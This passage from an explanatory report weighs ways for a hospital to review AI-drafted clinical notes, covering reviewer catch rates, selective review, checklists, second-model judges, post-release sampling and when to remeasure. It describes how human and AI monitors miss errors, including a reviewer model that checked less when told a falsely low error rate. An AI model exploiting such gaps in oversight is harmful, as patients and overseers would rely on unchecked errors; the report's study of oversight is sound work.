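1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)

Here *κ* is the average time needed to find an error when there is one. If reviewers catch 35% of errors in 45 seconds, *κ* is about 1.7 minutes. If missing an error loses *c* minutes and fixing a caught one takes *R* minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate *e* exceeds *e*† = *κ*/(*c*−*R*), and the best checking time is then *κ*·ln(*e*/*e*†).

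For errors that waste ten hours if missed and take a minute to fix, *e*† is 0.29%. The invented hospital should then spend about four minutes on each of the first model's drafts, which would raise the catch rate to about 90%. It should spend just under a minute on each of the second model's drafts.

These times are rough at best. The model behind them leaves out false corrections, which is why its results favor reviewing the second model's drafts even though the earlier calculation found that review made them worse. It also assumes that a longer search keeps finding errors, but a clinician who has forgotten what a patient said won't remember it by looking at the note for longer. Still, the results suggest that the hospital's problem may be that clinicians rush the review.

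As long as the error rate stays above *e*†, someone who checks for the best length of time lets through the same share of wrong outputs however good the AI is. A better AI then saves time without making the results more accurate. Overestimating the AI's reliability is also worse than underestimating it. If the error rate is high enough for some checking to be worthwhile either way, believing the AI is ten times more reliable than it is wastes nearly five times as much as believing it is ten times less reliable.

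Lijo tested the model's predictions on AI reviewers, not clinicians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, each of which it could look up. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either all nine figures or none. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong but the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. People may respond differently, but a hospital that uses a second model as a reviewer should be careful about telling it how accurate the first one is.

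### Reviewing only the high-risk drafts

Suppose the invented hospital can identify the fifth of its drafts that contains 70% of the errors. Reviewing those 2,000 drafts takes 25 hours and removes a net 70 errors. Reviewing the other 8,000 takes 100 hours and removes a net 16, which is more than six hours per error removed.

The hospital could also spend all 125 hours on the high-risk drafts, giving each almost four minutes. That would beat the current review if the catch rate rose from 35% to 43%. At a catch rate of 70%, it would remove a net 143 errors.

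The difficulty is finding the right fifth. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe READY, a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding which of an AI system's outputs people should review. It calculates the reliability of the whole arrangement as:

*R* = *c*·*a* + (1−*c*)·*a*ₕ

In this formula, *c* is the share of outputs that take effect unreviewed, *a* is the share of those unreviewed outputs that are right, and *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed outputs that end up right. An organisation can measure *a*ₕ or assume a value, but it has to state which it did.

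Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and the procedure sent all its answers for review.

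Chatrath and colleagues did not test any reviewers. They assumed that 90% of reviewed answers would end up right, and calculated that Sonnet 5 would still pass if this share were as low as 67.7%, and GPT-5.4 if it were as low as 80.5%. If half the answers sent for review were wrong, a reviewer with the invented hospital's rates would get 67% right, slightly too few even for Sonnet 5. Reaching 90% would require a catch rate of about 80%. Selective review sends people the hardest cases, so a hospital has to measure its reviewers on those cases.

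Clinicians' willingness to use a draft is not a safe guide to its risk. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated checker on 1,570 drafted replies. It found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians seem to avoid many of the bad ones. But the drafts they used were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fail to direct a patient to more urgent care, although this difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 used drafts. A rule based on the patient's message, such as reviewing every reply to a message about chest pain, would at least not depend on how plausible the draft looks.

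### Asking for a judgement before showing the draft

Making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's is meant to keep them from deferring to it, but the evidence that this improves accuracy is poor. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The AI's accuracy fell in stages from 90% to zero.

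Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate, but their final answers got worse as the AI did, so they must have abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. When the AI was always wrong, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between showing physicians the AI's answer first and showing it second, but physicians who saw it first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Outside medicine, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that delaying the AI's advice didn't significantly improve overall performance. People who asked for advice were also more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

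An early judgement also shows what a clinician knew before seeing the draft, and it may reassure patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in a written scenario made an assessment before looking at the AI's.

The hospital should keep that first judgement hidden from the model, which might copy it. Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies for cases where the model has to see it. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading input. Running the model 20 times and keeping only next steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut how often it repeated potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%.

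### Adding a fact checklist

With a checklist, the clinician looks for specific facts, which is easier than noticing that something is missing. The checklist could cover the most common problems in the three-scribe audit, such as missing allergies. Two of the scribes also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly withdrawn it, though only in one consultation.

Software can tailor the list to each note. Fox and colleagues built a checker that checks for one fact at a time and names any missing from the note. It detected 24.6% of notes with a planted omission and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. It misses most omissions, but when it flags a note, the clinician can see which fact to check.

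The best evidence from clinicians comes from Bedi and colleagues, whose tool highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from a summary. With the tool, the share of omissions brought to light during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0% without extra time, while the share clinicians detected themselves rose to 60.3%. These results are preliminary because they come from 75 reviews by the same three clinicians. If the invented hospital's catch rate rose in the same proportion as the clinicians' own detection, to 42%, its review would remove a net 106 errors a month instead of 86.

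Checklists suit short sources better. The tool highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts but 62% and 66% in two collections of hospital records, which is so much that a clinician might as well read the whole record.

### Using a second model

If all the invented hospital's errors are omissions, the judge that Fox and colleagues found best at detecting omissions would flag 111 (36.9%) of the 300 wrong drafts, slightly more than clinicians catch now. It would also flag about 600 (6.2%) of the correct drafts. If it rewrote every draft it flagged and introduced an error into even a fifth of the correct ones, it would add more errors than it removed.

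Having a clinician read the flagged drafts is safer. At the current catch rate, that would take nine hours a month and remove a net 38 errors. The clinician might do better because flagged drafts are more suspicious, or worse if the judge mainly finds errors the clinician would miss.

A hospital should also consider paying for a better first model. In Lijo's experiment, having Sonnet 5.5 check a cheaper model's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet 5.5 write the briefs itself. Neither arrangement let an error through.

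### Sampling after release

Sampling outputs after release mainly detects a rise in the error rate, so it can replace review only if the AI is already accurate enough without review. The argument for sampling is based more on calculations than on trials.

Suppose the invented hospital stops reviewing the second model's drafts and instead scores 200 notes a month against their sources, restarting full review if it finds four or more errors. With a true error rate of 0.5%, chance alone would trigger a restart in about 2% of months. If the error rate returned to 3%, the hospital would have about an 85% chance of catching it in the first month, but it would still have released up to 10,000 notes before detecting the rise.

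The table compares the options for the first model, whose error rate is 3%.

| Option | Clinician hours per month | Net errors removed | Minutes per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every draft, as now | 125 | 86 | 87 |
| Review every draft with a checklist (catch rate 42%) | 125 | 106 | 71 |
| Review only the high-risk fifth | 25 | 70 | 21 |
| Spend all the time on the high-risk fifth (catch rate 70%) | 125 | 143 | 52 |
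| Review only what a second model flags | 9 | 38 | 14 |

The option that costs the least per error removed also leaves the most errors in place, so the hospital has to decide how much removing each additional error is worth.

### Why a poor catch rate doesn't justify dropping review

The invented hospital's review is worth keeping even though clinicians catch only 35% of the errors. They miss 195 of the 300, but all 300 would remain without the review, and the 3% error rate is far above the hospital's break-even point.

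A catch rate also depends on how the review is set up. The hospital measured clinicians who had 45 seconds per note and perhaps no transcript. Every ten-percentage-point increase in the catch rate would remove another 30 errors a month, while eliminating false corrections would remove only 19. Before dropping the review, the hospital should find out which errors clinicians miss and why, change the review, and repeat the seeded-error audit.

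Dropping the review is reasonable if the error rate is clearly below the break-even rate, the harm weights don't reverse the result, and the redesigned reviews do no better. The first condition takes a lot of evidence to establish. By Lijo's rule of thumb, showing that an error rate is below a threshold requires auditing about three divided by the threshold drafts and finding no errors. For a threshold of 0.57%, that is about 526 drafts. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 7% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time.

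The hospital could allow some errors and audit more drafts, but it would need about 29,000 drafts to tell 0.5% from 0.57%. When the numbers are that close, the choice matters little for accuracy, and the 125 hours probably matter more. Some hospitals may have to keep the signature for legal reasons, but they can reduce the damage by asking clinicians to check the source before changing a clinical fact. These calculations can't settle the wider dispute over whether patients should accept AI acting alone.

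### When to measure again

The three rates change for different reasons, so a hospital doesn't have to repeat everything each time.

| What changed | What it probably affects | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or note template | error rate and types of error | score new drafts, then run a seeded audit with the new types of error |
| Workload or staffing | catch rate and false-correction rate | seeded audit |
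| Clinics or case mix | all three rates | both |
| Definition of an error | all three rates | rescore stored drafts and final versions |
| Harm weights or cost of time | none of the rates | the calculation |

This largely follows the rules that Chatrath and colleagues set for READY. An organisation can recalculate from existing records when only its assumptions change, but must run the system again when the model, its tools or the cases change. The rules allow rescoring only if the stored records contain everything the new definition needs, which is another reason to keep the source.

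A change in workload is easy to overlook because the AI stays the same. If the invented hospital's clinicians had to review twice as many notes in the same time, Lijo's search model predicts that their catch rate would fall from 35% to about 19%. Review would then remove a net 39 errors per 10,000 drafts, down from 86.

Hospitals can't rely on clinicians to notice when the AI gets worse. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues found that only six of 48 participants reported a decline without being asked, although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable. A slower decline in a busy clinic would probably be harder to spot. Suppliers may not announce updates either, so hospitals should also measure on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, even if nothing seems to have changed.
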